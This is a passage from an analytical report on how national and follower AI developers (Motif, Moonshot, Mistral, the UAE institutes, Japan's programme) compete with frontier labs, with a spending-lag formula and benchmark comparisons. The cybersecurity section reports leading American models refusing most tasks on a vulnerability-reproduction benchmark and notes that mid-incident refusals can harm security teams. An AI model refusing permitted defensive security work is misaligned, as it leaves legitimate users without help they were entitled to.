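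Moonshot says that changes in design and training gave K3 about 2.5 times the scaling efficiency of K2, released a year earlier. That gain would be large even for a leader. But Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3, and *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) notes that K3, unlike R1, was not priced as a discount substitute for American models.

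K3 weakens Ho's argument but doesn't refute it. He said that followers with a tenth of the compute probably could not compete at the frontier, but K3 came close for a few weeks, until the next American releases. It's unclear how close it came to the best existing models, because the blogger suspects that American developers were holding back stronger ones.

### How a start-up built Motif 3

Motif 3 is a harder case for Ho's argument. Motif Technologies spun out of Moreh, a Korean AI software company, in February 2025 with about ten people. Its chief executive, Lim Jung-hwan, has a doctorate in mathematics from Oxford and had led Moreh's AI team. The company released a small model that June and a larger one, with 12.7 billion parameters, in November. Training the larger one took 272,000 GPU-hours and 5.5 trillion tokens, about a third as much text as Meta and Alibaba had used for models of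 similar size.

Motif joined the foundation model project in February 2026 and had until 31 July to submit a model. The state lent it 768 of Nvidia's B200 GPUs, gave it 1.75 billion won ($1.3 million) to prepare its own data and set aside 10 billion won for joint data purchases, according to the Korean news site Digital Today. *Korea's Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* (Kan, Wang and Patel, 2026) reports that Motif had raised about $17 million from private investors.

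The team is very small for a model of this quality, though Lim has given two figures for its size. In July he said that five of his 25 employees were building the language model. In November, according to *엔비디아가 선택한 국산 AI 모티프* (서, 2026), he said that 14 people worked directly on model development, the same number as during the project. The smaller figure probably covers only the core of the work.

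Motif 3 has 314 billion parameters and uses only 13.2 billion for each token, choosing eight of the 384 experts in each of its main layers. Motif trained it from scratch in three stages:

- **Pre-training.** The model read about 12.5 trillion tokens. About 70% came from Nemotron, a collection of training data that Nvidia publishes free of charge, and Motif collected and processed most of the rest itself.
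- **General fine-tuning.** Motif trained the model on worked examples, again drawn mainly from Nvidia's public data. It used an early version to find the points where the model tended to fail, then added corrected examples of those points.
- **Specialists.** Motif made seven specialist copies, for work such as mathematics, software engineering and using office tools. It trained six of them with GRPO, then distilled all seven back into a single model.

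The design borrows from several Chinese developers. It takes MLA and a technique for predicting several tokens at once from DeepSeek, a method for keeping training stable from Moonshot, and part of the attention mechanism from Alibaba's Qwen team. Motif's main addition is a way of filtering irrelevant text out of the model's attention. In a test on models of about 10 billion parameters, it needed 9.2% fewer tokens than MLA to reach the same training result.

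Motif also designed its own tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens. On a sample of Korean Wikipedia, the tokeniser needed 24% fewer tokens than Alibaba's Qwen3.5 and 37% fewer than DeepSeek V4. Each token adds to the cost of running a model, so this saves money for Korean users, a saving that foreign developers have less reason to pursue.

In April, Lim had argued that nobody could beat the big technology companies by using Nvidia's general-purpose tools, according to Digital Today (2026). Motif wrote its own software for pre-training, but for the GRPO stage it plugged its own software into Nvidia's open library.

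Kan and colleagues estimate that compute cost about $15 million in total, including experiments. This is believable, since renting 768 GPUs for five months at about $5.40 an hour each would cost that much. The main run was probably a small part of the total. Assuming six operations per active parameter per token, pre-training took about 10<sup>24</sup> operations, less than a third of DeepSeek V3's total. Motif's GPUs would have needed about 20 days for this at the speed DeepSeek achieved.

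In July a preview version tied with DeepSeek V4 Pro on the Intelligence Index. Motif announced that the preview was the best model from any country except the United States and China, according to *'독파모' 참여 모티프 "글로벌 AI 평가서 오픈소스 3위권 진입* (서, 2026). The final version did better in August, and Kan and colleagues called it the best open model from outside China, ahead of those from Nvidia and Thinking Machines Lab.

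Measured by 8-bit speed, Motif's GPUs were equivalent to about 1,700 H100s, a thousandth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. The crude calculation would put a developer with that little compute four or five years behind the leaders, but Motif 3 was about six months behind on the index. Either a late entrant's savings are far larger than several-fold, or the index leaves out much of what the extra compute adds.

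Both are probably true. Motif got a great deal for free that others had paid for, including most of its data. Some of that data may have been distilled from stronger models, since one dataset Motif cites for its fine-tuning was made for distillation. This is probably why Motif saved more than Ho's estimate, which treats each route separately.

Motif's own results also show that the model is weaker on science than on practical tasks. It scored 35.3 on a test of banking tasks, ahead of the five Chinese models in Motif's comparison, and came within a tenth of a point of the best score on a test of command-line work. But it had the lowest scores of the six on GPQA and on a test of scientific programming. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, it scored 6.6, compared with 12.9 for DeepSeek V4 Pro. Small models that learned from bigger ones tend to have this profile, carrying out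 tasks well but with less knowledge.

Users and outside experts both ranked Motif 3 last of the four models in the state competition. Kan and colleagues find those rankings baffling and point out that the user tests were not blind, which may have favored better-known companies. They also accept that someone could argue Motif had tuned its model to the benchmarks.

For Korea, Motif 3 is good evidence that a small, skilled team can come close to the leading open models for less than 1% of the frontier project's state budget, but weak evidence about the cost of going further. The $15 million excludes salaries and what Nvidia and the Chinese laboratories spent on the work Motif reused. Motif also relied on foreign suppliers. Nvidia made its chips and supplied most of its data. On 9 November, Nvidia announced a plan to invest in Motif, but the deal had not closed ten days later.

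### What could close these routes

Of these methods, distillation is the most open to challenge. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers, and alleges that MiniMax collected at least 10 million exchanges. If each ran to 10,000 tokens, as Lambert suggests, that would be 100 billion tokens, 25 times as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1. Several Chinese laboratories deny the practice, and the outside evidence is ambiguous. Researchers have compared the characteristic phrases of different models to guess which were trained on another's output, but similar hints have led some to suspect that Anthropic trained on DeepSeek's.

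OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' answers to build competing models, so a government programme could hardly do so openly. Open models such as DeepSeek's R1 are a safer source. R1's licence allows free copying and broad reuse, so a Korean team could distil from it without breaking any terms. But the team would then be learning from an open model, already months behind the frontier.

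American developers may also stop selling their strongest models. Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos from 24 February 2026, but only selected organisations could use it when the company launched it in April. Kan and colleagues report that the US government then temporarily banned Fable 5 and delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Astra. They think OpenAI and Anthropic may eventually stop letting outside software use their most capable models at all. Followers could not then distil from those models, and would have less chance to study their capabilities.

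The supply of open models is also less certain than it looks. Alibaba has kept its best models closed since mid-2024 while publishing most of the others. Baidu, another Chinese company, did the opposite and opened ERNIE 4.5 after DeepSeek's success. Moonshot still publishes its weights, but any company that earns more than $20 million a year selling access to models must negotiate a separate agreement before offering K3.

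Motif is moving the same way. It released Motif 3 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and sell the model without paying. The Korean telecoms company KT now sells access to it without owing Motif any money. For Motif 4, due in early 2027, Lim is considering selling licences or taking a share of other companies' revenue.

If the Chinese laboratories stopped publishing tomorrow, Korean developers could still use MLA, GRPO and every model they had already downloaded. But they would have to find further improvements through their own experiments, an expense that late entrants now mostly avoid.

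## Keeping up after catching up

If those routes stay open, a small team can get close to the leaders for a while, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3 in July 2026. Staying close costs more than getting close once, because the leaders spend far more each year. A follower that wants to stay six months behind has to raise its spending as fast as they do. A calculation shows how far behind a given budget leaves a country, and how quickly the gap grows if the budget stays fixed.

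### A formula for the lag

Let g be the factor by which a leader's spending grows in a year, and d the factor by which the cost of reaching a fixed level of performance falls in a year, as chips get cheaper and developers find better methods and data. The spending ratio, r, is the leader's spending in a year divided by the follower's spending in the same year.

Suppose the leader spends $10 billion this year and the follower $1 billion, so r is 10. For illustration, suppose also that g = 2.5, d = 3 and both budgets grow at the same rate. A year from now the follower has $2.5 billion, but the performance that cost the leader $10 billion still costs $3.3 billion. Nearly two months later, the follower's budget and the cost are both about $2.85 billion, so the follower can match what the leader could do about 14 months earlier.

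More generally, if the leader spends S today, the follower's budget L years later is S × g<sup>L</sup> / r, and the leader's old level then costs S / d<sup>L</sup>. The follower reaches that level when the two amounts are equal, which happens when r = (g × d)<sup>L</sup>. Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives the lag in years:

L = ln r / ln(g × d)

With the same values, a ratio of 40 gives a lag of about 22 months, so a follower with a quarter of the money is only eight months further behind. Because the lag depends on the logarithm of the ratio, doubling the follower's budget shortens the lag by only about four months, whether the follower was one year behind or three.

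The lag stays constant only if the ratio does, so the follower's budget has to grow 2.5-fold every year. If the budget stays flat, the ratio rises 2.5-fold a year and the lag grows by ln 2.5 / ln 7.5, or about five and a half months, each year. The follower's models still improve, because the same money buys more each year. But the follower makes only six and a half months of the leader's progress each year, so if it started 14 months behind, it would be nearly 25 months behind after two years.

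### Current growth rates

Leaders' spending is growing faster than the illustrative 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the yearly growth in compute spending at fourfold for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about as much as in the whole first half. The cost of training frontier models has risen 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so 3.5 is a reasonable value for g. According to Stan (2026), *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, OpenAI also raised the compute bill it projected to investors by more than 40% in five months.

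The value of d is much less certain. One part is the price of chips. Epoch AI estimates that the average dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. The larger part is software progress, meaning that better algorithms and data reduce the computation needed to reach a given level of capability.

Researchers usually estimate software progress by choosing a benchmark score, listing the models that reached it with less and less computation, and fitting a line through them. Few developers publish their training compute, so a line may have only a few points, and some results are absurd, such as a 30,000-fold gain in a year. Many estimates also assume that all developers have equally good software at any given time. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold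 and fiftyfold.

Other estimates fall on both sides of that guess. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists three between roughly threefold and fourfold, but they agree less than they seem to, because the one from *The Price of Progress* (2025) measures the cost of running models, not training them. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the AI safety research institute MIRI, uses the Intelligence Index and counts only the model that reached each level with the least computation so far. This measure is very close to d, since a follower also wants to match an existing level with the least computation. But the 60-fold figure depends on subjective weights, and developers who tune small models to benchmarks push it up.

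The table uses g = 3.5 and multiplies each software estimate by 1.5 for cheaper chips to get d.

| Software progress a year | d | Lag at a ratio of 10 | Lag at a ratio of 40 | Lag added each year by a flat budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 3 | 12 months | 19 months | 6.4 months |
| 3-fold | 4.5 | 10 months | 16 months | 5.5 months |
| 10-fold | 15 | 7 months | 11 months | 3.8 months |
| 50-fold | 75 | 5 months | 8 months | 2.7 months |

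The software estimates differ by a factor of 25, but the lags differ by a factor of less than two and a half. MIRI's figure would give almost the same lags as the last row. The lag depends even less on g. In the third row, changing g from 2.5 to 4 changes the lag at a ratio of 10 by less than a month. The value of g matters more for a country with a flat budget, which falls another three months behind each year if g is 2.5 and another four if g is 4.

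A country that buys its chips once does worse than one that spends the same amount every year, because the yearly spending buys faster chips each time. A cluster bought in 2027 will be no faster in 2030. Under the tenfold estimate of software progress, a fixed cluster falls behind by about five months a year.

Korea's planned cluster of 10,000 GPUs is of this kind. At Anthropic's pace in the first half of 2026, its research compute was nearly 20 times the Korean cluster's. At its third-quarter pace, the ratio is already about 40 if two-thirds of its compute still goes to research and training, and it will probably rise further before the Korean chips are running. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals will cost $103 billion a year once suppliers have delivered the capacity, which implies a ratio of about 110. On the tenfold estimate, a ratio of 40 means a lag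 of 11 months, and a ratio of 110 means a lag of 14 months.

Private money would help less than its size suggests. If the project grew from 4.7 trillion won to the 16 trillion an opposition lawmaker described, the lag would shrink by about four months. Annual increases matter more in the long run, but Korea's have recently been too small to keep the lag from growing. The government's whole AI budget is due to rise by about two-thirds in 2027, but even if the project's funding grew at that rate every year, the lag would lengthen by about two months a year.

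### Comparing the formula with observed lags

Most estimates put the best Chinese and open models four to seven months behind. With the illustrative values of g and d, a lag of that length implies a spending ratio of only two to three. But Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Z.ai and MiniMax combined, so followers must get three to five times as much from each dollar as the leaders do. This fits the several-fold saving Ho attributes to distillation.

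The fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because the ratio and the lag describe different companies. The ratio comes from two start-ups that had to publish their accounts, while the lag is based on whichever Chinese or open model was best at the time, often one from Alibaba, DeepSeek or Moonshot. Alibaba can spend far more than either start-up. Taking the best of several developers also shortens the lag, since only one of them has to do well.

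Data from one company, Z.ai, provide a rough test of the formula. If Z.ai kept up its early 2025 pace, it spent about $380 million on compute that year, and Anthropic spent about 18 times as much. For that ratio, the formula gives a lag of 17 months with the illustrative values and nine months with the tenfold software estimate. Britain's AI Security Institute put Z.ai's GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind in cyber capability. This estimate covers only one skill and was made a year after the spending, but it also suggests that a follower lags less than the formula predicts.

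The three-to-five-fold saving has a second problem. Epoch AI thinks that much of what researchers call software progress comes from better data, including text written by stronger models. A high value of d therefore already includes some of what followers save by distillation, and applying the saving as well counts that part twice. With the tenfold estimate, a ratio of 10 gives a lag of seven months without any extra saving.

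A planner can use either a low d with a separate saving for followers or a high d without one. At Korea's ratio of 40, the illustrative values with a fourfold saving give about 14 months, and the tenfold estimate alone gives about 11. The earlier estimate of 13 months came from a cruder calculation that counted only the growth in training compute and used the lower ratio of early 2026.

The formula predicts that a constant ratio produces a constant lag, which is roughly what has happened so far. Epoch AI's Ho guesses that the overall compute gap between American and Chinese developers has not changed much, and thinks this is why the capability gap has not either. But Tang Jie, the founder and chief scientist of Z.ai, says the gap between the two countries may actually be widening.

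The formula predicts poorly for very small developers. With a thousandth of OpenAI's compute, Motif should have been 21 months behind even on the tenfold estimate, but it was six months behind. It needed so little compute because it reused other developers' work, and it may not be able to repeat this as it approaches the frontier, where there is less to reuse.

Some improvements also work better in larger training runs, so d may be lower for followers than for leaders. In one experiment that Epoch AI describes, the Transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than an older design in a run of 10<sup>15</sup> operations, and 26 times less in a run 30 times as large. Those runs were tiny by today's standards, and nobody has shown that the pattern continues at full size. If it does, a country with a small cluster will gain less from each new method than assumed in the table.

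### What could widen the gap

The formula treats g as fixed, but a leader's spending depends partly on how well its models sell. Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 14 times that of a year earlier, while the cost of serving its customers was 2.3 times as high. After paying that cost, it kept 85 cents of each dollar of revenue, up from 12 cents a year earlier. Partner fees and marketing reduced the 85 cents to 66. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's annualized revenue rose from $13 billion to over $40 billion in the year to August.

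A better model brings in more customers, and their money pays for an even better one. A state-funded follower needs its parliament to approve each budget increase, and customers will pay less for a model that is a year behind. The ratio could therefore grow even if both developers' models improved at the same rate.

A newer cause of divergence is that the leading developers use AI to speed up their own research. In April, Ho called this a wildcard. He thought the gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and that they could widen the gap between developers within a few years even if the compute gap stayed the same.

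The best evidence since then is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which the blogger thezvi quotes at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI, or recursive self-improvement, means AI that improves its own successors). METR, a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews with staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a figure of 1.3 or three. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

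METR was confident that the speed-up did not come from faster growth in training compute, and thought that AI probably accounted for most of it. Anthropic's staff estimated that its best internal model made them around 12 times as productive on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. If that is right, something other than their working speed must be limiting progress to twice its old rate. But the staff may be overestimating, and METR found such reports hard to interpret. METR saw no clear sign of a bottleneck that would stop the acceleration in the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

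In the formula, the lag shrinks if AI speeds up everyone's progress and grows if it speeds up only the leaders'. If AI doubled the pace for leaders and followers alike, the lag in months would halve, because the frontier would cover the same distance in half the time, but followers would be no closer in ability. Epoch AI's index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, so a four-month lag is about five points at that pace and over nine at twice the pace. A government that tracked only the lag in months could mistake faster progress for catching up.

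In the worst case, only the leader accelerates. If it makes two years of progress each year while the follower keeps to the old pace, the time the follower needs to reach the leader's current level grows by a year every year. Followers also use AI for research, though, and a Korean engineer can buy Claude or download a Chinese model. But they can use only models that someone has released, and they pay market prices to run them, while leaders use their own models at cost and in huge quantities. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at list prices, has recently doubled about every month, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

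The methods behind the speed-up will also be hard to copy. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, said publishing it could give others a roadmap to go faster. OpenAI's release of o1 gave other developers enough of a hint to build their own reasoning models within months, but a company's products reveal less about improvements in how it organises research.

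Leaders are also keeping stronger models to themselves. According to The Indian Express, METR's study covered three models that Anthropic had finished training between July and October but not released. Followers cannot distil from such models. If a follower's saving from distillation fell from fourfold to twofold, its lag would grow by two to four months, depending on d. On public models alone, thezvi grants that one could argue Anthropic made a single jump with Mythos and otherwise kept to its old rate of progress. The acceleration is clearer once the unreleased models are included. A Korean target based on the best model on sale would not reflect much of that acceleration until Anthropic released those models.

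### What could narrow it

The leaders cannot keep quadrupling their compute for long. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. If they kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world's total tripled, their share would reach about 80% within five years. After that they could grow only as fast as the industry makes and installs chips. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, and a one-gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build.

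Korea would gain less from such a shortage than the formula suggests, because it buys from the same suppliers. The leaders have reserved capacity years ahead, some of it into the 2030s, so Korea's order for 2027 would have to compete with theirs. However, a small cluster needs little power.

The leaders could also choose to slow down. On 12 September, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures can catch up, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported a voluntary slowdown, while President Trump and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed it. METR's data, which run to late October, show no slowdown yet.

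If the leaders did stop, a follower that carried on at its old pace would close the gap by up to a month for every month of the pause. It would probably move more slowly, because it would have no new leading models to learn from. If the leaders slowed their releases but not their research, Korea would be worse off than under a pause, because the gap to the models on sale would shrink while the gap to the best existing models grew.

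Extra capability might also bring smaller and smaller benefits, which would make a lag matter less. Tests show little sign of this. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* looked at four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, with reasoning models improving two to three times as fast as earlier ones. But for fixed tasks, such as drafting routine official letters, the benefits of extra capability have probably already shrunk.

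### If investment slumps

A sharp fall in AI investment is the event most likely to change the leaders' spending quickly. Capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, about 3% of US GDP, and takes up most of the operating profits of the cloud companies leading it. According to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026), OpenAI expects to spend $45 billion more than it takes in this year and $40 billion more next year, so it depends on investors continuing to fund it. It also expects its revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027.

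Anthropic has the opposite worry. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that its compute contracts are fixed while its customers can leave at any time. Its largest deals would cost $103 billion a year, more than twice its annual revenue at the second quarter's pace. Even so, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concluded in August that money is unlikely to be the immediate limit on the leaders' growth.

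A slump would not take away the chips the leaders already had. Anthropic can cancel its deal with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, at 90 days' notice from early 2027, but it can cancel most of its other deals only if the supplier fails to deliver. A company in trouble might cut its research to keep serving customers, or sell its capacity cheaply to someone else. Even with flat spending, the world's stock of AI compute would keep growing for years.

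By this formula, Korea would gain on the leaders during a slump only if it kept increasing its budget. If the leaders' spending stopped growing and Korea's stayed flat too, the ratio would remain at 40 and the difference in ability would not change. But the lag would eventually lengthen from 11 to 16 months, on the tenfold software estimate, because the leaders would take longer to make the same progress. If the leaders then halved their spending while Korea kept its own steady, the lag would fall by only about three months.

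That would be difficult for Korea in particular. Samsung and SK hynix sell memory to the data centres funded by the boom, and tax revenue from chip sales has helped to pay for the government's AI budget. GPU rental prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. A slump would make GPUs cheaper, but it would also cut the revenue Korea needs to buy them. France or Japan, which depend less on memory chips, would find it easier to keep spending through a downturn. Korea could reduce the risk by setting aside some of the boom's tax revenue for the project now, before it knows whether the first model has worked.

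## What France, the UAE, Japan and Switzerland got for their money

France, the United Arab Emirates, Japan and Switzerland have each taken a different approach to funding a national model. France has a start-up with private investors, the UAE has state institutes with access to very large amounts of capital, Japan plans to subsidise a group of companies, and Switzerland relied on two public universities and a public supercomputer. None of the four has a model near the top of the rankings. The best French model is about level with the best Korean model of August 2026, and the French company has just raised almost exactly what the Korean state plans to put into its frontier AI project.

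Artificial Analysis has revised its Intelligence Index since it tested Korea's models in August, so a score of 38 in October can be better than one of 47 from August. The two versions can be compared roughly using Moonshot's Kimi K3, which scored 57 in August and 44 on version 4.3.2 in October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*. Motif 3, the best Korean entry, had 82% of Kimi K3's score in August. Harder tests take more points from weak models than from strong ones, so a model tested in October looks slightly worse on this measure than it would have in August.

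### France: Mistral

Mistral AI, a private company founded in Paris in 2023, pays for its models with money from investors, banks and customers. Its founders had worked on large models at Google DeepMind and Meta. The French state helps mainly through Bpifrance, its public investment bank, which owns shares in Mistral and has lent it money. It also helps with publicity. Woodward and Rogoyski's *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) recounts that after Washington restricted Claude Fable 5 in June, the French president warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight.

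Mistral raised €600 million in June 2024. In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, invested €1.3 billion. Techzine's *Mistral raises €723M to expand its AI infrastructure* calls ASML the majority shareholder, which can't be right, because the round valued Mistral at €11.7 billion and ASML's money would have bought about 11% of the company. In 2026 Mistral raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €21 billion. This was the largest equity round that any European technology company had completed, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*.

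The €3 billion is worth about $3.5 billion, the same as the Korean state's funding for the frontier AI project, and Samsung Electronics led the round. Mistral has not said how much came from Samsung. Korea is looking for companies to match its state funding, and its largest company has just backed the French competitor. Some of the other money is public. Luxembourg invested directly, and the European Commission is a backer of the Scaleup Europe Fund, which co-led the round, according to The Paypers' *Mistral raises EUR 3 billion, reaches EUR 21 billion valuation*.

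Mistral also borrowed €723 million from seven banks, its first debt for infrastructure. The loan is for a data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, south of Paris, that Mistral planned to open in the second half of 2026, with 44 megawatts of power and 13,800 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The loan works out to about $62,000 per chip, roughly a fifth of what Korea has budgeted for each Vera Rubin GPU, but the GB300 is a generation older and the loan may not cover the whole cost. By 8-bit speed, the 13,800 chips are equivalent to about 30,000 H100s, a third of Korea's planned cluster. The equivalent could be twice as high, because Techzine describes each GB300 as carrying two GPUs.

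Mistral later set a larger target of 200 megawatts of computing capacity in Europe by the end of 2027, including a $1.2 billion campus in Sweden. Its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, told the Financial Times that the new money would give it compute "very comparable to what the Chinese labs have", according to ITPro's *Samsung backs Mistral in record-breaking €3 billion funding round*.

Mensch also said that the compute Mistral owns would grow "around 100% in the next five years". He probably meant that Mistral would own close to 100% of the compute it uses, since he had just said that the long-term plan was to rely entirely on capacity that Mistral builds itself. The Paypers took him to mean that the compute Mistral owns would double, but that would be far slower growth than the American leaders' and hard to reconcile with going from 44 to 200 megawatts by 2027.

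Mistral released a preview of its current flagship, Large 4, in October 2026. The model has about a trillion parameters and uses roughly 49 billion of them at a time. Mistral trained it on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell GPUs, according to Gerke's *Large 4*. Motif had 768 GPUs of the same generation. Mistral trained the model from scratch in its own European data centres, according to Computertrends' *Mistral uvádí Large 4, svůj zatím nejvýkonnější model s otevřenými váhami*. If Mistral ran all 3,800 GPUs for 90 days at 30% of their 8-bit speed, the run took about 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. That is a tenth of what Korea's planned cluster could do in the same time, and less than half of California's threshold for a frontier model. Renting the GPUs at $5.40 an hour each would have cost about $44 million.

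The preview scored 38 on version 4.3.2 of the index, or 86% of Kimi K3's score. Artificial Analysis ranked it the best model from outside the United States and China, ahead of Motif 3 and every other Korean model then on the index. In August, the firm had called Korea a clear third in the world.

At least five Chinese open models were still ahead of Large 4, and most of them were much cheaper to use. MiMo-V2.6-Pro, from the electronics company Xiaomi, is about the same size as Large 4. It scored 46 and cost $0.13 per task, compared with $1.13 for Large 4 at its list price and half that at its launch discount. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash scored 42 with less than a third of Large 4's parameters. On version 5, which has harder tests, the finished Large 4 scores 26, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*. That is 40% of Claude Fable 5.2's score, but well above the 5 points of Mistral's next-best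 model, Medium 3.5.

Large 4 does best in cybersecurity. It scored 82%, the highest of any model, on CyberGym-E2E, which tests whether a model can reproduce a real flaw in open-source software and then repair it. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 0% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 1% because both refused the tasks. They beat Large 4 on the other two tests in the firm's cyber index, though they declined some tasks there too. On one of them, DeepsecBench, GPT-6 Astra scored 37%, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 27% and Large 4 scored 16%.

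Large 4's lead on CyberGym is therefore weak evidence of its skill relative to the American models. The model is still useful to security teams, because a refusal in the middle of an attack can do as much harm as an outage. Mistral gave selected security companies and state institutions a version with fewer restrictions before the full release. However, a government could get nearly the same result from a Chinese model. MiMo-V2.6-Pro scored 79% on CyberGym and beat Large 4 on the overall cyber index, 56 to 50.

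More than 125 large companies use Mistral's technology, including Airbus, ASML and the bank HSBC. Mistral expects its annual recurring revenue to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to Mint's *Mistral's €3 billion open AI bet*. Anthropic earned that much about every eight days in the second quarter of 2026. But $1 billion is far more than any Korean developer is likely to earn from its models soon, and it would pay for part of Mistral's next model.

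Customers who could download a better Chinese model for free pay Mistral partly for continuity. Mensch says they want to be sure of getting better models in a year, and that Mistral can promise this only if it keeps training its own. He also argues that Chinese developers seldom deal directly with companies outside China, and that Beijing could one day restrict exports. Korean ministers give similar reasons for wanting a domestic model. Mistral has shown that some companies will pay for that assurance, at least while its models are reasonably close to the best open ones.

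### The UAE: Falcon and K2

The UAE's government pays for its models through institutes and companies that it owns or backs. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi developed the Falcon family of open-weight models, which first appeared in 2023. The newer K2 models come from the Institute of Foundation Models at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI). G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group, has worked on some of them. (Moonshot's Kimi K2 is unrelated.)

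The UAE has put more money into AI than any other country of its size. It has reportedly invested about $148 billion at home and abroad since early 2024, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. That is about twelve times the Korean government's proposed AI budget for 2027, but it covers AI of every kind, and the country's models probably account for very little of it. MBZUAI (2026) launched its latest models, K2 Horizon, without disclosing their cost or how many chips it used. The largest of them uses fewer parameters at a time than DeepSeek V3, so unless the institute trained it on far more text, the final training run probably also cost only millions of dollars.

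The UAE has agreed a framework with the United States for a five-gigawatt AI campus, equal to about 60% of what Korea's science minister expects all Korean AI data centres to need by 2029. The campus is still mostly a plan, and American companies will probably use much of it. To get the chips, the UAE accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China. The UAE could therefore get more compute than Korea, but the US government has more say over how the UAE uses it.

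The institute's models have quickly become more independent. Its first K2 Think, a reasoning model from September 2025, was a further-trained version of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 (Çelebi, *MBZUAI unveils K2 Think reasoning model based on Qwen 2.5*, 2025). In January 2026 the institute, G42 and the American chip company Cerebras released K2 Think V2, a 70-billion-parameter model built on the institute's own base model. MBZUAI called it the first in the series to be open from end to end. The change removed a Chinese foundation that could have become awkward, whether or not the American conditions had anything to do with it.

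K2 Horizon followed on 3 September 2026, with six models of 0.9 billion to 375 billion parameters. The institute's licence allows commercial use. The launch announcement described the training data and code as already public, but Hugging Face's *K2 Horizon 375B A23B FP8*, the download page for the largest model, said they would be released later.

In late October that largest model scored 31 on the Intelligence Index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Análisis de inteligencia, rendimiento y precio de K2 Horizon 375B A23B*. This was probably on the same version of the index as Large 4's 38, in which case K2 Horizon had 70% of Kimi K3's score. The typical large open model scored 18, so 31 is respectable, but it doesn't support the developers' statement that the model is competitive with closed frontier models on long tasks. The slightly smaller GLM-5.3-Flash scored 11 points more.

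Some of the people, like the chips, came from abroad. The institute opened in May 2025 and has offices in Abu Dhabi, Silicon Valley and Paris. Eric Xing, its founder and the university's president, spent most of his career at American universities. Because the institute has offices where researchers already live, it doesn't have to persuade them to move, as Korea hopes to do, but know-how that builds up in California is easier to lose.

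The institute has said more about K2 Horizon's intended uses than about its users. It designed the smallest model to run on watches and glasses, the next two for phones, and the largest for companies. It suggests uses in energy, logistics, healthcare and public services. Artificial Analysis lists the largest model at $0.00 per token from its single provider, so someone other than the user is paying for the chips. A free service can attract developers, but its usage gives little evidence of whether anyone would choose the model at a normal price. The institute had no revenue comparable to Mistral's to report at launch, and the state can afford to go without such revenue for longer than most states could.

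### Japan: a trillion yen over five years

Japan's programme is the closest to Korea's in design, because the state pays companies to build a model together. Japanese newspapers reported in December 2025 that the government planned to provide about one trillion yen over five years, starting with the 2026 fiscal year. The money was to go to a new company, set up by SoftBank, the AI developer Preferred Networks and other firms, to develop a model with about a trillion parameters. The sum was about $6.4 billion at the exchange rate then, nearly twice the Korean state's funding for its frontier project.

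The trillion yen is planned spending, and Japan's parliament must approve it in five separate annual budgets. The first fiscal year runs until March 2027. The plan averages about $1.3 billion a year, roughly double the yearly cost of Korea's planned cluster if its GPUs last five years.

Japan's yearly payments let it keep buying newer chips, while Korea buys only once, but Japan will still fall behind on a flat budget. At its third-quarter 2026 rate, Anthropic's research compute costs about 20 times Japan's average yearly subsidy. Under the growth rates that put Korea about 11 months behind, Japan would be nine months behind in the first year and about two years behind by the fifth. The actual gap may be smaller, since the leaders are unlikely to keep growing that fast for so long. The nine-month estimate assumes the whole subsidy goes to research compute, but some of it will have to pay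 for staff and data.

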